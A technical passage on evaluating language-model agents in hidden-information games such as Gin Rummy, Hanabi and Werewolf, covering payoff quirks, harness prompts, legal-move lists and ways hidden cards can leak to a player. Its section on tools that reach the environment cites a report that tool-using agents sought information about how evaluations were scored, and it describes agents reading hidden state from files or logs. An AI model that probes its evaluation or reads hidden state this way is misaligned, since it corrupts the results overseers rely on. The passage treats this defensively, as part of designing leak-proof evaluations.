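An LM agent that reads the mask therefore doesn't have to find its melds or add up its deadwood to know whether it can knock. The mask also identifies every card in the player's hand, so showing it to the opponent would be a serious leak. When the hand ends, the program automatically finds the best arrangement of melds.

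An illegal move ends the game, and the player who made it receives −1 while the other receives 0. This is worse than any ordinary loss, in which the loser receives minus their deadwood divided by 100. Ten cards without a meld total at most 98 points, so the lowest score for an ordinary loss is −0.98. A more typical loss with 25 points of deadwood gives −0.25, a quarter of the penalty for an illegal move.

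Even a low error rate matters because a hand contains many decisions. Kelidari and colleagues found that a language model chose legal moves 98.2% of the time when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and 79.3% of the time with a terse prompt. If errors were independent, the model would make 20 decisions without an illegal move about 70% of the time with the first prompt and about 1% with the second. The average payoff would then depend much more on whether the model could give a legal move than on how well it played.

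### Why an undercut goes unpunished

PettingZoo replaces RLCard's payoff function with its own, which gives a player one of three results:

- 0.5 for knocking
- 1 for going gin
- minus the player's deadwood divided by 100 otherwise.

The reward function doesn't compare the two hands, so a knocker receives 0.5 whatever the opponent holds. It also ignores laying off, because it calculates the opponent's deadwood using only the opponent's own melds.

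Suppose the player in the example knocks with 9 points of deadwood. The opponent turns out to hold three eights, a run from the ten to the king of clubs, and A♠ A♦ 2♣. The opponent therefore has only 4 points of deadwood, and none of those three cards fits the knocker's melds. The first row below shows the result, and the other two show what would happen if the opponent held more:

| Opponent's deadwood | Ordinary score | Knocker's payoff in gin_rummy_v4 | Opponent's payoff in gin_rummy_v4 |
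|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | opponent scores 15 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 9 | opponent scores 10 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| 30 | knocker scores 21 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

This removes one of the main reasons to estimate the opponent's hand. Suppose the player believes the opponent has 4 points of deadwood with probability *q*, and 30 otherwise. Under ordinary scoring, the expected gain from knocking is 21(1 − *q*) − 15*q* = 21 − 36*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 7/12. In gin_rummy_v4, the reward for knocking is 0.5 for every value of *q*.

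A good estimate of the opponent's hand still helps a player avoid discarding cards the opponent needs and judge whether their own missing cards are likely to be in the stock. It also helps a player who could knock decide whether there is time to wait for gin.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a player who waits will either go gin, with probability *p*, or lose with 9 points of deadwood. The expected payoff of waiting is then *p* − 0.09(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.5 only if *p* is above about 54%. The opponent's hand affects *p*, because an opponent who is close to knocking leaves less time to go gin. But a player who knocks at the first opportunity doesn't need to estimate *p*, so a good average payoff is weak evidence that an LM agent has reasoned about the hidden cards.

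The payoffs also complicate Kelidari and colleagues' conclusion that strong play knocks early. Their rule-based player knocks as soon as it can and ignores the opponent's hidden cards. When they made it wait for gin instead, its win rate against one of their trained agents fell from 70% to 15%.

However, they count any positive score as a win. If the scores come from the environment's payoff function, a knocker wins even when the opponent has less deadwood. Early knocking would then look safer than it is in ordinary Gin Rummy, where it may still be good but risks an undercut.

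The game is also not zero-sum under these payoffs. The two players' payoffs add up to 0.46 in the first row of the table and 0.20 in the third. If the hand is dead, both players lose points for their deadwood, whereas under the usual rules neither scores. An equilibrium policy therefore lacks the worst-case guarantee it has in a two-player zero-sum game like Kuhn poker.

Evaluators can change the rewards for knocking and gin, but both are fixed amounts, so changing them cannot restore the undercut. To include it, evaluators would have to write a new payoff function or score the final hands separately.

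Even the 0.5 for a knock isn't certain. Nikelroid, in *[Bug Report] Gin Rummy environment seed / pay-off inconsistency for RLCard*, reports receiving RLCard's default of 0.2 instead. The example in the report resets the environment with a seed, a number meant to make the shuffle repeatable. A plausible explanation is that seeding rebuilds the RLCard game and discards PettingZoo's payoff function.

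Evaluators often use seeds to give every agent the same deals, so they could run into this without noticing. With a reward of 0.2 for a knock, the player in the last calculation should wait for gin whenever *p* is above about 27%, half the previous threshold. Two evaluators using the same environment with different rewards could disagree about which agent made the better choice.

### OpenSpiel's version

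OpenSpiel also includes Gin Rummy, and Lehrach and colleagues used it as one of ten games in their tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two versions differ in almost everything a player has to do apart from drawing and discarding:

| | gin_rummy_v4 | OpenSpiel version in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 110 | 241 |
| Numbers in the observation | 208 | 644 |
| Player's own deadwood total | player has to work it out | included in the text observation |
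| Legal moves | included as a mask | not shown |
| Arranging melds after a knock | program does it | players do it |
| Undercuts | no effect on the knocker | knocker loses points |

Most of the extra actions are for melds. There are 65 sets and 120 runs of three to five cards. Longer runs don't need their own actions because they can be split into shorter ones. The 241 actions consist of one for each of these 185 melds, one for each of the 52 cards, and four for drawing from either pile, passing and knocking.

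Lehrach and colleagues also list an information state of 655 numbers, only 11 more than the observation, so it probably adds little about earlier turns. In their bargaining game, by contrast, the information state has 309 numbers and the observation has 93. They gave Gemini its history of observations and actions separately, along with the rules and five example games.

The text observation shows the player's cards in a grid with one row per suit, in the order spades, clubs, diamonds, hearts. PettingZoo's order is spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs. A harness that confused the two orders would swap every heart with the club of the same rank. The swapped hand would contain equivalent melds and the same amount of deadwood, so the mistake might go unnoticed until the LM agent tried to discard a card it didn't have.

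OpenSpiel's fuller rules are also harder to reproduce. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a program for each game from the rules and examples. After 500 calls to the model, its Gin Rummy programs still correctly predicted the effects of fewer than 80% of moves in new games, while its programs for the other four games with hidden information reached at least 98%. The researchers suspect the main difficulty was the scoring, which involves knocks, lay-offs, deadwood and undercuts. gin_rummy_v4 leaves out or automates nearly all of these.

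When Gemini chose its own moves, it played 200 games against an agent that planned with one of the generated programs, and none reached a normal end. Gemini forfeited 199 by failing to give a legal move, and its opponent forfeited the other. The penalty for each forfeit was 123 points, the same as the loss for a player with the worst possible hand when the opponent goes gin with a 25-point bonus. Gemini's average losses of 120.54 points when it moved second and 123 when it moved first therefore measure only its failure to give legal moves.

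## What does the language model read at each turn?

Gemini forfeited nearly all its games of OpenSpiel's Gin Rummy when its prompt did not list the legal moves. GameLab, which ranks language models by having them play games against each other, lists the available actions in every prompt. GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* includes the full prompts, so readers can check how much the harness helps the model.

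### One turn in GameLab's harness

The harness sends the model a system prompt and a turn prompt. The system prompt contains the rules, the scoring and the reply format, and stays the same throughout. The turn prompt describes the current position. A single turn can take three replies, because drawing, deciding whether to knock and discarding are separate phases.

Take the example hand from the previous section, just before the player draws the king of diamonds. The player holds 4♠ 5♠ 6♠, 9♥ 9♦ 9♣, A♥, 3♥, 2♦ and 3♣, and the opponent has just discarded the jack of hearts. The turn would go like this:

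1. The draw prompt shows the ten cards, 9 points of deadwood, the jack on top of the discard pile, 27 cards in the stock and 10 in the opponent's hand. The model replies in JSON, a structured text format, to choose one of the two piles.
2. If the model draws the king from the stock, it then decides whether to knock.
3. If it passes, it names a card to discard.

The prompt could mislead a model about whether it can knock. The rules in the system prompt allow a knock with 10 or fewer points of deadwood, and they put this decision before the discard. The player's eleven cards contain 19 points of deadwood, but discarding the king would leave 9. The prompt doesn't make clear which total the harness shows, and a model that saw 19 might reasonably think it couldn't knock.

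Each item in the prompt takes some work away from the model and leaves some for it to do:

| Item | Work the harness does | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | recalling this version's rules | applying them |
| Player's hand | remembering the cards | planning new melds |
| Deadwood total | arranging and adding up the current hand | comparing possible discards |
| Top discard | remembering the last card | judging whether to take it |
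| Stock size | counting draws | judging how much time is left |
| Last three discards | remembering recent discards | inferring what the opponent wants |
| Available actions | checking what is legal | choosing |
| Melds after a knock | finding the best arrangement | laying off cards if the opponent knocked |

The deadwood total removes only part of the meld arithmetic. Choosing a discard depends on how much deadwood each option would leave, which the harness doesn't calculate. In the example, discarding the king leaves 9 points, while discarding the three of hearts leaves 16. The total is most useful for deciding whether to knock, when the hand is already settled.

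### Errors and retries

If the reply is malformed, ambiguous or illegal, the harness sends an error prompt with the model's reply, the available actions and a description of the problem. The model gets up to three tries.

Retries can change results a lot. With the terse prompt, Kelidari and colleagues' language model would get through 20 decisions without an error only about 1% of the time. If it had three independent tries at each decision, it would get through all 20 about 84% of the time. In practice the tries aren't independent. The error message might help the model correct its mistake, or the model might repeat the same misunderstanding three times.

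Allowing retries makes win rates more informative about strategy, but it hides unreliability unless evaluators also report how often the first try fails. GameLab could calculate that rate because it records every raw reply.

Each of the three tries in a turn can take up to 120 seconds, but the whole turn can take only 200. A model that uses all 120 seconds on a failed first try has at most 80 seconds left for the other two.

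### Same prompts, different settings

All models in GameLab's experiment receive the same prompts, but their settings differ. In its example match, Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, plays against a "fast non-reasoning" version of Grok 4.1 with a limit of 8,192.

The smaller limit probably matters little, since a reply in the required format takes only a few dozen tokens. The choice of version could matter much more, because GameLab instructs every model to reply with JSON only and no explanation. A model that reasons privately before it replies can still work through the position, but a non-reasoning model has to choose its move without first writing out any reasoning.

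GameLab otherwise keeps the default settings, to see how capable the models are without tuning. This is a sensible way to find out what an ordinary user would get, but it is less useful for comparing how well models reason.

### Illegal moves and playing styles

Every model in GameLab's experiment tried at least once to discard a card it had just taken from the discard pile, although the system prompt forbids this. GameLab concludes that none of the models fully understands the game.

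The harness may be partly responsible for the mistake. The turn prompt has no line for the card the player has just drawn. If the harness doesn't include the model's earlier replies, a model choosing a discard may have to work out which card it picked up, or rely on the list of available actions to exclude it. GameLab also doesn't report how often the mistake happened, and one instance in dozens of games would be weak evidence about understanding.

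GameLab also found differences in style. These are the figures in GameLab's *Leaderboards*, where each model played 80 episodes:

| Model | Wins by knocking | Wins by gin | Average deadwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 9.6% | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3% | 11.3% | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 44.2% | 15.4 |

GameLab describes Claude as a conservative player that keeps its deadwood low and knocks sooner than the others, and GPT-5.2 as more willing to wait for gin. The figures clearly support the description of GPT-5.2. They don't distinguish Claude from Gemini in how often each model wins by knocking, although Claude's deadwood was lower.

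Waiting for gin can make sense under these rules. The system prompt gives a 25-point bonus for gin, so against an opponent with 30 points of deadwood, gin earns 55 points, while knocking with 9 points of deadwood earns at most 21. A preference for gin could therefore come from the scoring in the prompt as well as from the model's general style. GameLab's *Gin Rummy*, a separate description of the test, gives the bonus as 20 points, so it helps to know which version produced a given result.

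### What three discards leave out

The two GameLab descriptions also differ on what history the model receives. *Gin Rummy* lists past draws and discards among the contents of the prompt, but the example settings for the experiment include only the last three discards, which GameLab says is meant to imitate what a human would remember. The two descriptions may be of different versions of the harness.

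A prompt that contains only discards never directly shows which cards the opponent picked up, and those are the only cards the player can be certain the opponent holds. A Gin Rummy player who could remember only three things about a game would do better to remember the opponent's pick-ups than the latest discards.

In the example, the opponent took the eight of clubs a few turns ago. Suppose the last three discards were the seven of diamonds, the ten of diamonds and the jack of hearts. The model would then have no record of the eight or of two older discards. After it drew the king, the opponent's ten cards could be any of the 38 cards missing from the prompt, so there would be C(38, 10), or about 473 million, possible hands. With the full record, a player would have only 70.6 million to consider.

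A list of recent discards can be misleading. Suppose the player discards a seven, and the opponent takes it and discards a queen. If the harness lists discards in the order they happened, the seven will still be on the list. A model could easily assume that the seven is in the discard pile when it is in the opponent's hand.

The stock size shows how many draws came from the discard pile, but not who made them or which cards they took. The stock starts with 31 cards, so if it has 25 left after nine draws, three of the draws must have come from the discard pile.

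GameLab's setting doesn't test whether a model can remember a long game, because the harness removes part of the game's history. To test memory, the harness would have to supply the full history or let the model keep notes.

### Does a longer history help?

More history doesn't always improve play. *PlaySuite* (2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on video games and included the previous 0, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the prompt. On one set of games, the average progress score fell from 0.946 with no history to 0.778 with three steps and 0.740 with ten.

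That result may not carry over to card games. If the current screen shows nearly everything that matters, old screens are mostly a distraction, but in Gin Rummy the history contains evidence that the current position doesn't. Kingston and colleagues provide a more relevant test by varying the amount of memory in games with hidden information.

Move history can matter even in games without hidden information. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) included the last ten moves in its chess prompts because games without them often ended in draws by repetition. The current board alone doesn't show whether a position has occurred before.

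Another test used a "blindfold" mode, in which the model receives the moves but has to work out the board. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 gave a legal move 82.5% of the time when it saw the board and 44.6% when it didn't. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell only from 98.0% to 86.9%. The moves are enough to reconstruct the board, so the drop measures how well each model can keep track of it.

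### What a list of legal moves changes

Chess is a convenient way to study legal-move lists because there are no hidden cards to complicate the results. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 positions with and without a list. They also used a chess engine to check how often each model chose one of the three best moves. These are some of the results when the model could see the board and write out its reasoning:

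| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top three, with list | Top three, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |

The list nearly eliminates illegal moves, but it doesn't make a weak player play well. With the list, Qwen3 8B went from almost always breaking the rules to almost never breaking them, but it still chose good moves slightly less often than a player picking legal moves at random, which chose them 14.8% of the time.

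GPT-4.1, Gemini and o3 found a top move more often without the list, but only by about three percentage points, which could be partly chance. Perhaps a list sometimes leads a model to pick an option without analyzing the board.

A list of legal moves can also hide that a model has lost track of the game. In blindfold mode, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking gave legal moves 97.8% of the time with a list and 43.6% without one. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was following the game almost perfectly.

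How the model gets the list of legal moves matters too. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the model normally has to request the board or the legal moves before it can use them. Under this setup, o4-mini scored 73.3% against an opponent that moved at random, with a draw counted as half a win. Its score rose to 96.7% when the prompt included both from the start. Having to request the same information made the task harder.

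When the models could no longer request legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Kolasani and colleagues suggest that some models need this help, while others may do better relying on their own reasoning. Each score comes from only 30 games.

*AutoHarness* (2026) leaves the valid moves out of the prompt and has a language model write a program that checks whether a move is legal. The model revises the program when the environment reports mistakes. This tests whether a model can build its own tool, rather than whether it can apply the rules afresh at every turn.

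### Asking for reasoning first

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the information in it. In Kelidari and colleagues' Gin Rummy experiment, the step-by-step prompt led to far fewer illegal moves than the terse one. A version that read the board from an image gave a legal move only about 10% of the time.

The image result involved a vision-language model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. It probably reflects difficulty reading the cards more than ignorance of the rules. The text result shows the prompt's effect more directly. An evaluator using the terse prompt might conclude that the model didn't know how to play, when a request to think first would have fixed most of the errors. The better play was slow, though, with the language models taking between 9 and 27 seconds per move.

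By default, the reply format in Game Reasoning Arena's *Prompting System* has a field for the reasoning followed by a field for the action. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the action can explain the choice but can't improve it.

Extra structure doesn't always help. When *PlaySuite* required models to state an overall strategy in each reply, their average score fell slightly on one set of games, from 0.785 to 0.747, and hardly changed on another. Stating a general strategy may be less useful than working through the details of the current move.

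### Hanabi: seeing every hand but your own

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own.

The team tries to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card in a pile is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

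- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a pile
- discard a card, which can recover a hint token
- spend one of up to eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand.

Hints also give negative information. If a teammate points out that a player's second card is red, the player knows that their other cards aren't red. A good player keeps track of this for every card, and of what teammates know about their own hands.

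PettingZoo's *Hanabi* lets evaluators choose how much information the agent receives. The *minimal* setting is meant to show what a human would see. *Card knowledge* adds past hints and simple deductions such as "this card is not red". *Seer* shows every card, including the player's own, which removes the hidden information.

Card knowledge takes up 350 of the 658 numbers in the standard two-player observation. The code includes it by default, but PettingZoo's usage example selects the minimal setting. Two researchers could therefore both think they were using the standard game while giving their players different amounts of help.

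### Seventeen models, three prompts

The largest test of these choices with language models comes from Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with every player on a team using the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size. The researchers used three prompts:

- **Watson**, the minimal prompt, shows the current position, the visible hands and what players know directly from hints.
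- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and numbers each card could still be, based on earlier hints. It also gives strategic advice and asks the model to estimate probabilities step by step.
- **Mycroft** removes the computed lists. The model writes down what each player knows about their cards, and the harness returns these notes on its next turn.

All three prompts list the legal moves, so the experiment tests how well models choose moves and keep track of information more than whether they know the rules.

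Even with Sherlock, the model has to keep track of some information itself, because Sherlock's lists ignore cards that have already been played or discarded. In one published example, the harness shows that a card is blue and could be any number from 1 to 5. Nine of the ten blue cards are already on the table, so a player who counted them would know that the card is the missing 4.

The extra help added from Watson to Sherlock raised the average scores of some models trained to reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Scores fell for most models without this training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and the GPT-4.1 family lost 2.4 on average.

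Sherlock also has longer instructions than Watson and a different reply format, so we can't conclude that the computed lists themselves hurt the weaker models. Models explain their reasoning before rating the possible moves with Watson, but rate the moves first with Sherlock. Ramesh and colleagues noticed that models such as GPT-4.1 sometimes gave bad ratings that affected the rest of the reply, and they suggest that putting the reasoning first would probably remove the disadvantage.

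In a smaller experiment, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal ten times with different prompts. With the prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier set of tests, it averaged 14.5 points with lists of possible cards and 15.4 without them. With the Sherlock prompt, which includes the lists and instructions to use them in calculations, it averaged 16.1. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model may ignore useful information unless the prompt includes instructions for using it.

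**From Sherlock to Mycroft.** Keeping their own notes made things harder for all four of the leading models tested this way. The average score fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. The table shows approximate average scores for two of them, along with a small model that the researchers trained on Hanabi games:

| Model | Sherlock: computed lists | Mycroft: own notes |
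|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 12.3 | 8.3 |

The notes were often poor. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini rate samples of them against the game program's correct deductions. Grok-3-mini's notes averaged 0.46 and o4-mini's own averaged 0.25. Grok-3-mini also scored higher. The ratings depend on o4-mini's judgement, although a program could have checked the notes exactly if they had used a fixed format.

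The drop doesn't measure only bookkeeping either, because Mycroft also no longer shows what teammates know about their own cards and makes each reply longer. With the trained Qwen model, Mycroft used about twice as many input tokens as Sherlock and 31% more output tokens.

Even with Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, roughly level with the lower quarter of human scores in 80,699 recorded games. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help. But scores are sensitive to the prompt, which is a reason to be careful with any single result. SPIN-Bench reported 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues reported 14.2 for the same model with their minimal prompt.

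### Should the harness do the bookkeeping?

The case for helping the model count and remember is that it isolates strategy. If a model loses because it miscounted its deadwood, the loss is weak evidence about whether it can judge when to knock. Many evaluators also compare models with an equilibrium policy, which assumes perfect recall. If the harness has discarded old moves, that policy uses more information than the model has.

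The argument against giving the model a list of possible cards is that keeping track of them is part of playing well. Much of the difficulty of Hanabi and Gin Rummy comes from remembering what happened and working out what it implies. A model that can use such a list but can't produce one would struggle in a task where nobody had written a program to make it. The results with Mycroft suggest that models do differ in this ability, since o3's performance dropped much less than o4-mini's when each had to keep its own notes.

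Both arguments are right about different kinds of help. The rules entitle a player to a record of what it has seen and done, so leaving that record out changes the game. A deadwood total has one correct answer, and supplying it does little to solve the strategic problem. Listing what each hidden card could be gives the model some of the inference that these games are supposed to test, and supplying an estimate of the opponent's hand would give it most of that inference.

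The most informative way to test any aid beyond the basic record is to play the same deals with and without it. The difference in scores shows how much the model depends on the aid, but only if the rest of the prompt stays the same, as a recent test on Chinese chess illustrates.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) compared models that received regular board updates with models that didn't. Without updates, the average success rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, and losses caused by invalid or missing commands rose from 2.7% to 27.6% of attempts. That looked like strong evidence that the models couldn't keep track of the board.

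But the researchers had also changed the prompt and removed some of the commands the models could use. They retested GPT-5.5 on positions it had previously solved. It won 39.7% of attempts with the board updates and commands, and 38.1% without either but with the same prompt. With the original restricted prompt, it won only 9.5%. Most of the drop had therefore come from the change in the prompt rather than the loss of board updates.

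## How can hidden cards leak to a player?

An *information leak* is any route by which a player receives hidden state that the rules deny it. The opponent's cards might appear in a picture, an error message or a file. A leak can make an LM agent seem very good at inferring its opponent's hand when it is only reading the cards. Researchers sometimes show a player the hidden cards on purpose, to measure how much seeing them helps, but a leak gives the same advantage without anyone knowing.

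### An exact requirement

If two states differ only in what a player may not know, the player must receive exactly the same information in both. Let *r*(*h*) be the record that the rules entitle a player to after history *h*, and let *o*(*h*) be everything the player actually receives. For any two histories *h* and *h*′:

if *r*(*h*) = *r*(*h*′), then *o*(*h*) = *o*(*h*′)

The evaluator has to derive the record *r*(*h*) from the rules of the game. If the evaluator took it from what the environment sent, a leaked card would count as part of the record, and the environment would pass despite the leak.

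For an LM agent, *o*(*h*) includes everything in the prompt, such as legal moves, rewards and error messages. It also includes anything the agent can look up.

OpenSpiel's documentation gives an example from Kuhn poker. Player 1 holds the jack and passes, and player 2 holds the queen and bets. Player 1's record is the string "0pb", which stands for the jack, a pass and a bet. If player 2 held the king instead, player 1's string would have to stay the same.

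### The exchange test

An evaluator can check for leaks by moving hidden cards around:

1. Pause the game and save everything the player receives.
2. Exchange some of the opponent's hidden cards with cards from the stock.
3. Request the observation again and rebuild the prompt.
4. Compare the two versions character by character.

In the Gin Rummy hand from the earlier sections, the player has just drawn the king of diamonds. The opponent holds the eight of clubs, taken from the discard pile, and nine cards that the player hasn't seen: 8♠ 8♥ 10♣ J♣ Q♣ K♣ A♠ A♦ 2♣. The evaluator swaps the opponent's king of clubs with the seven of spades in the stock.

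The exchange matters to the player, who holds 4♠ 5♠ 6♠ and could have extended that run with the seven. But the player has no legitimate way to know about the exchange, so all 208 numbers in the card rows and all 110 in the legal-action mask must stay the same. The eight of clubs must stay where it is because the player saw the opponent take it.

The order in which a harness lists cards can reveal hidden ones. If it lists the 35 unseen cards with the 26 stock cards first and the opponent's nine last, the order gives away the opponent's hand. Swapping a stock card with one of the opponent's changes the order of this list but not the cards in it, so a test for leaks should compare the exact text.

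A single exchange can miss a leak that affects other cards or another part of the turn, so evaluators should repeat the test with different cards, before and after each draw, and for both the waiting player and the one about to move.

For games that support it, OpenSpiel's *resample_from_infostate* function does the exchange automatically. It keeps one player's private information and all public information fixed, and gives the other players new hidden cards. It samples uniformly from the possible deals, which is fine for finding leaks but not for estimating the opponent's hand, because uniform sampling doesn't account for the evidence from the opponent's moves.

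GameLab states that its Gin Rummy harness gives the model only the visible game state, which excludes the opponent's hidden cards. The exchange test is a way to check such a statement.

### A picture of both hands

A player who is shown the picture that gin_rummy_v4 produces can see the opponent's hand. In PettingZoo's source code, the *render* function draws every card in both hands face up, with one hand above the discard pile and the other below it. It has no setting for drawing the table from one player's point of view.

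That is convenient for a person watching a game. But if a harness sends the picture to a model that reads images, the model can see the opponent's whole hand. To test play from images, an evaluator needs to write a new drawing function or cover one of the hands.

### A mask for the wrong player

The legal-action mask can also leak hidden cards. According to PettingZoo's documentation, a player's mask contains ones only when that player is about to move. But the *observe* function in gin_rummy_v4 builds the mask from a single shared list of the next legal moves, without checking which player the observation is for. If the harness requests an observation for the waiting player, that player gets the mover's mask.

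Suppose the player in the example discards the king of diamonds without knocking, and the opponent draws the five of diamonds from the stock. The opponent can now discard any of eleven cards, so these discard actions are legal:

6, 13, 26, 32, 36, 46, 52, 54, 55, 56, 57

Subtracting 6 from each number gives the column of a card in the opponent's hand. The player should have to consider about 184 million possible hands, but could read the exact one from the mask. The mask also marks the discards that would let the opponent knock, so the player would learn that a knock is possible.

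The exchange test catches this. These are the relevant entries in the waiting player's mask:

| Entry | Opponent holds K♣ | Opponent holds 7♠ instead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (discard 7♠) | 0 | 1 |
| 57 (discard K♣) | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary turn-by-turn play doesn't trigger the leak. PettingZoo's usage example gets each observation from the function *last*. In PettingZoo's general base class, *last* calls *observe* only for the player whose turn it is, and that player is allowed to see the mask.

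The problem arises if a harness calls *observe* directly for the waiting player. An evaluator might do this to ask an agent what it believes about the opponent's hand, or to update both players after every move. If the evaluator is asking about beliefs, the agent's answers could look very accurate.

Evaluators should check the card rows in the same situation. The *observe* function returns the rows it gets from RLCard for the named player, so their accuracy depends on RLCard's code. PettingZoo's version history lists a fix for "arbitrary calls to observe()", which suggests such calls have caused problems before.

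The mask is easy to fix by returning zeros unless the named player is about to move. OpenSpiel lets a harness request a particular player's legal moves, but the harness still has to put them in that player's prompt.

### Seeds that give away the deal

Anyone with a shuffle's seed and the same version of the software can reproduce the deal, including the order of the stock, which neither player is supposed to know. PettingZoo's published usage example for Gin Rummy uses the seed 42. An agent that knew the seed and could run code might be able to reconstruct the whole deal.

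Repeating a deal can reveal hidden cards even to an agent that can't run code. To reduce the effect of luck, evaluators may have two agents play the same deal twice, swapping seats for the second game. If an agent keeps its notes or conversation from the first game, it starts the second knowing the opponent's cards. Clearing the agent's memory between games prevents this. Evaluators can also keep the seeds secret until the test is over, then publish them so that others can repeat the test.

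The exchange test doesn't detect a leaked seed. If the seed appears in the prompt, moving two cards by hand doesn't change the seed, so the prompts from before and after the move still match. The evaluator has to search the prompt and the agent's files for the seed.

An agent's choices can also reveal a leak. Suppose an agent holding the queen in Kuhn poker faces 200 bets when its opponent holds the jack and 200 when its opponent holds the king, and calls 60% of the time against the jack and 40% against the king. The difference is about four standard errors, which would be strong evidence of a leak.

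This method is harder to use in Gin Rummy because the same position rarely occurs twice. The opponent's cards also influence the opponent's earlier moves, so an agent's choices can correlate with the hidden hand without a leak.

### Conversations, error messages and logs

Evaluators often have one model play both seats. This is safe if the harness keeps a separate conversation for each seat, as LangChain's example harness *Petting Zoo* does. If both seats share a conversation, each player's prompt contains the other's cards. Shared notes or an automatic summary of the game could cause the same problem.

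To test for this, an evaluator has to exchange the cards at the deal and replay the game from there, because changing only the current state would leave the earlier messages as they were.

Error messages can leak hidden cards when the program that writes them has access to the full state. Suppose a model tries to discard the king of clubs without holding it. "You do not hold that card" is a safe reply, but "that card is in your opponent's hand" reveals a hidden card. The evaluator can test for this leak by sending the same illegal move before and after exchanging the hidden cards and checking that the replies match.

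Crash reports are a less obvious risk. If the environment stops with an error, the report may contain the values of its variables, including both hands. A harness that pastes the whole report into a retry prompt would show the model its opponent's hand.

Evaluators need the hidden cards in the logs to score decisions afterwards, but the agent shouldn't be able to read the logs during the game. It also shouldn't be able to call functions that return the full state, such as *get_perfect_information*, which DATA Lab's RLCard provides for some of its games.

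### Tools that reach the environment

An agent that can run commands or open files may be able to find hidden cards even if they aren't in its prompt. The environment has to store both hands somewhere, possibly in a saved game, a log or the memory of a program the agent can inspect.

Such leaks are a practical concern. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents with tools had sought information about how an evaluation was scored.

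An agent that is told not to look at the hidden cards may still have access to them. It is safer to run the environment on a separate machine that accepts moves and returns only the player's own observation. The exchange test can then cover everything that passes between the two machines.

### Keeping roles secret in Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of information isolation. The game is Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile side and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. This version has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter.

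Werewolves know their teammates, the seer can check one player each night, and the witch sees whom the werewolves have chosen to kill. Putting all this private information in one shared prompt would reveal it to every player and ruin the game.

Before each decision, the program builds a separate context for the player from four things:

- the public history
- the player's own private history
- public facts such as who is still alive
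- the player's legal actions.

Only the game engine stores the true roles. The program converts each player's context to plain JSON before sending it to the model, so the model gets text rather than a link to a game object that might contain the roles. Evaluators use the true roles to judge decisions only after the game.

Information can also leak through what the players say. A model might accidentally include its private reasoning in a public speech. Gao and colleagues use a filter to check each reply for this before it enters the game. The filter caught one case, and they report that no leaks got through. If they counted leaks using the filter's own rules, though, the count would exclude any that the filter failed to recognise.

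They also ran 1,138 automated software tests, all of which passed. Some checked that the agents received isolated contexts and that the program didn't use the true roles to update beliefs during play.

The program logs public and private events, along with a record of each decision that includes the agent's role, the prompt version, the chosen action and any retries. These logs can be used to replay a game and see what went wrong. But the decision record contains a summary of the model's input, which could omit the line that leaked a role. Saving the full prompt would make leaks easier to find.

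### When a failed call looks like a bad move

The logs also help separate poor strategy from technical faults. If a model's reply is unusable, a harness may play a *fallback* move to keep the game going. Unless the log marks the fallback, it looks like the model's own decision.

LangChain's harness plays a random legal move when retries fail, so a technical failure could look like bad or good play by the model. In the Gin Rummy example, the player has twelve legal actions after drawing the king of diamonds. Six would discard a card from a meld, which would look like a serious mistake. Another would discard the king and knock, earning 0.5 under PettingZoo's payoffs.

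In Werewolf, a failed call can hurt one side more than the other. If the witch's call fails, the program may skip the witch's action and the chance to save someone is lost, but if one werewolf's call fails, the others can still choose a victim. An unreliable connection could therefore make the werewolves look like better strategists.

Gao and colleagues found few faults in their games. In one set of 200 games, agents made 11,724 decisions with no failed model calls, no retries and 28 fallbacks (0.24% of decisions, or about one every seven games).

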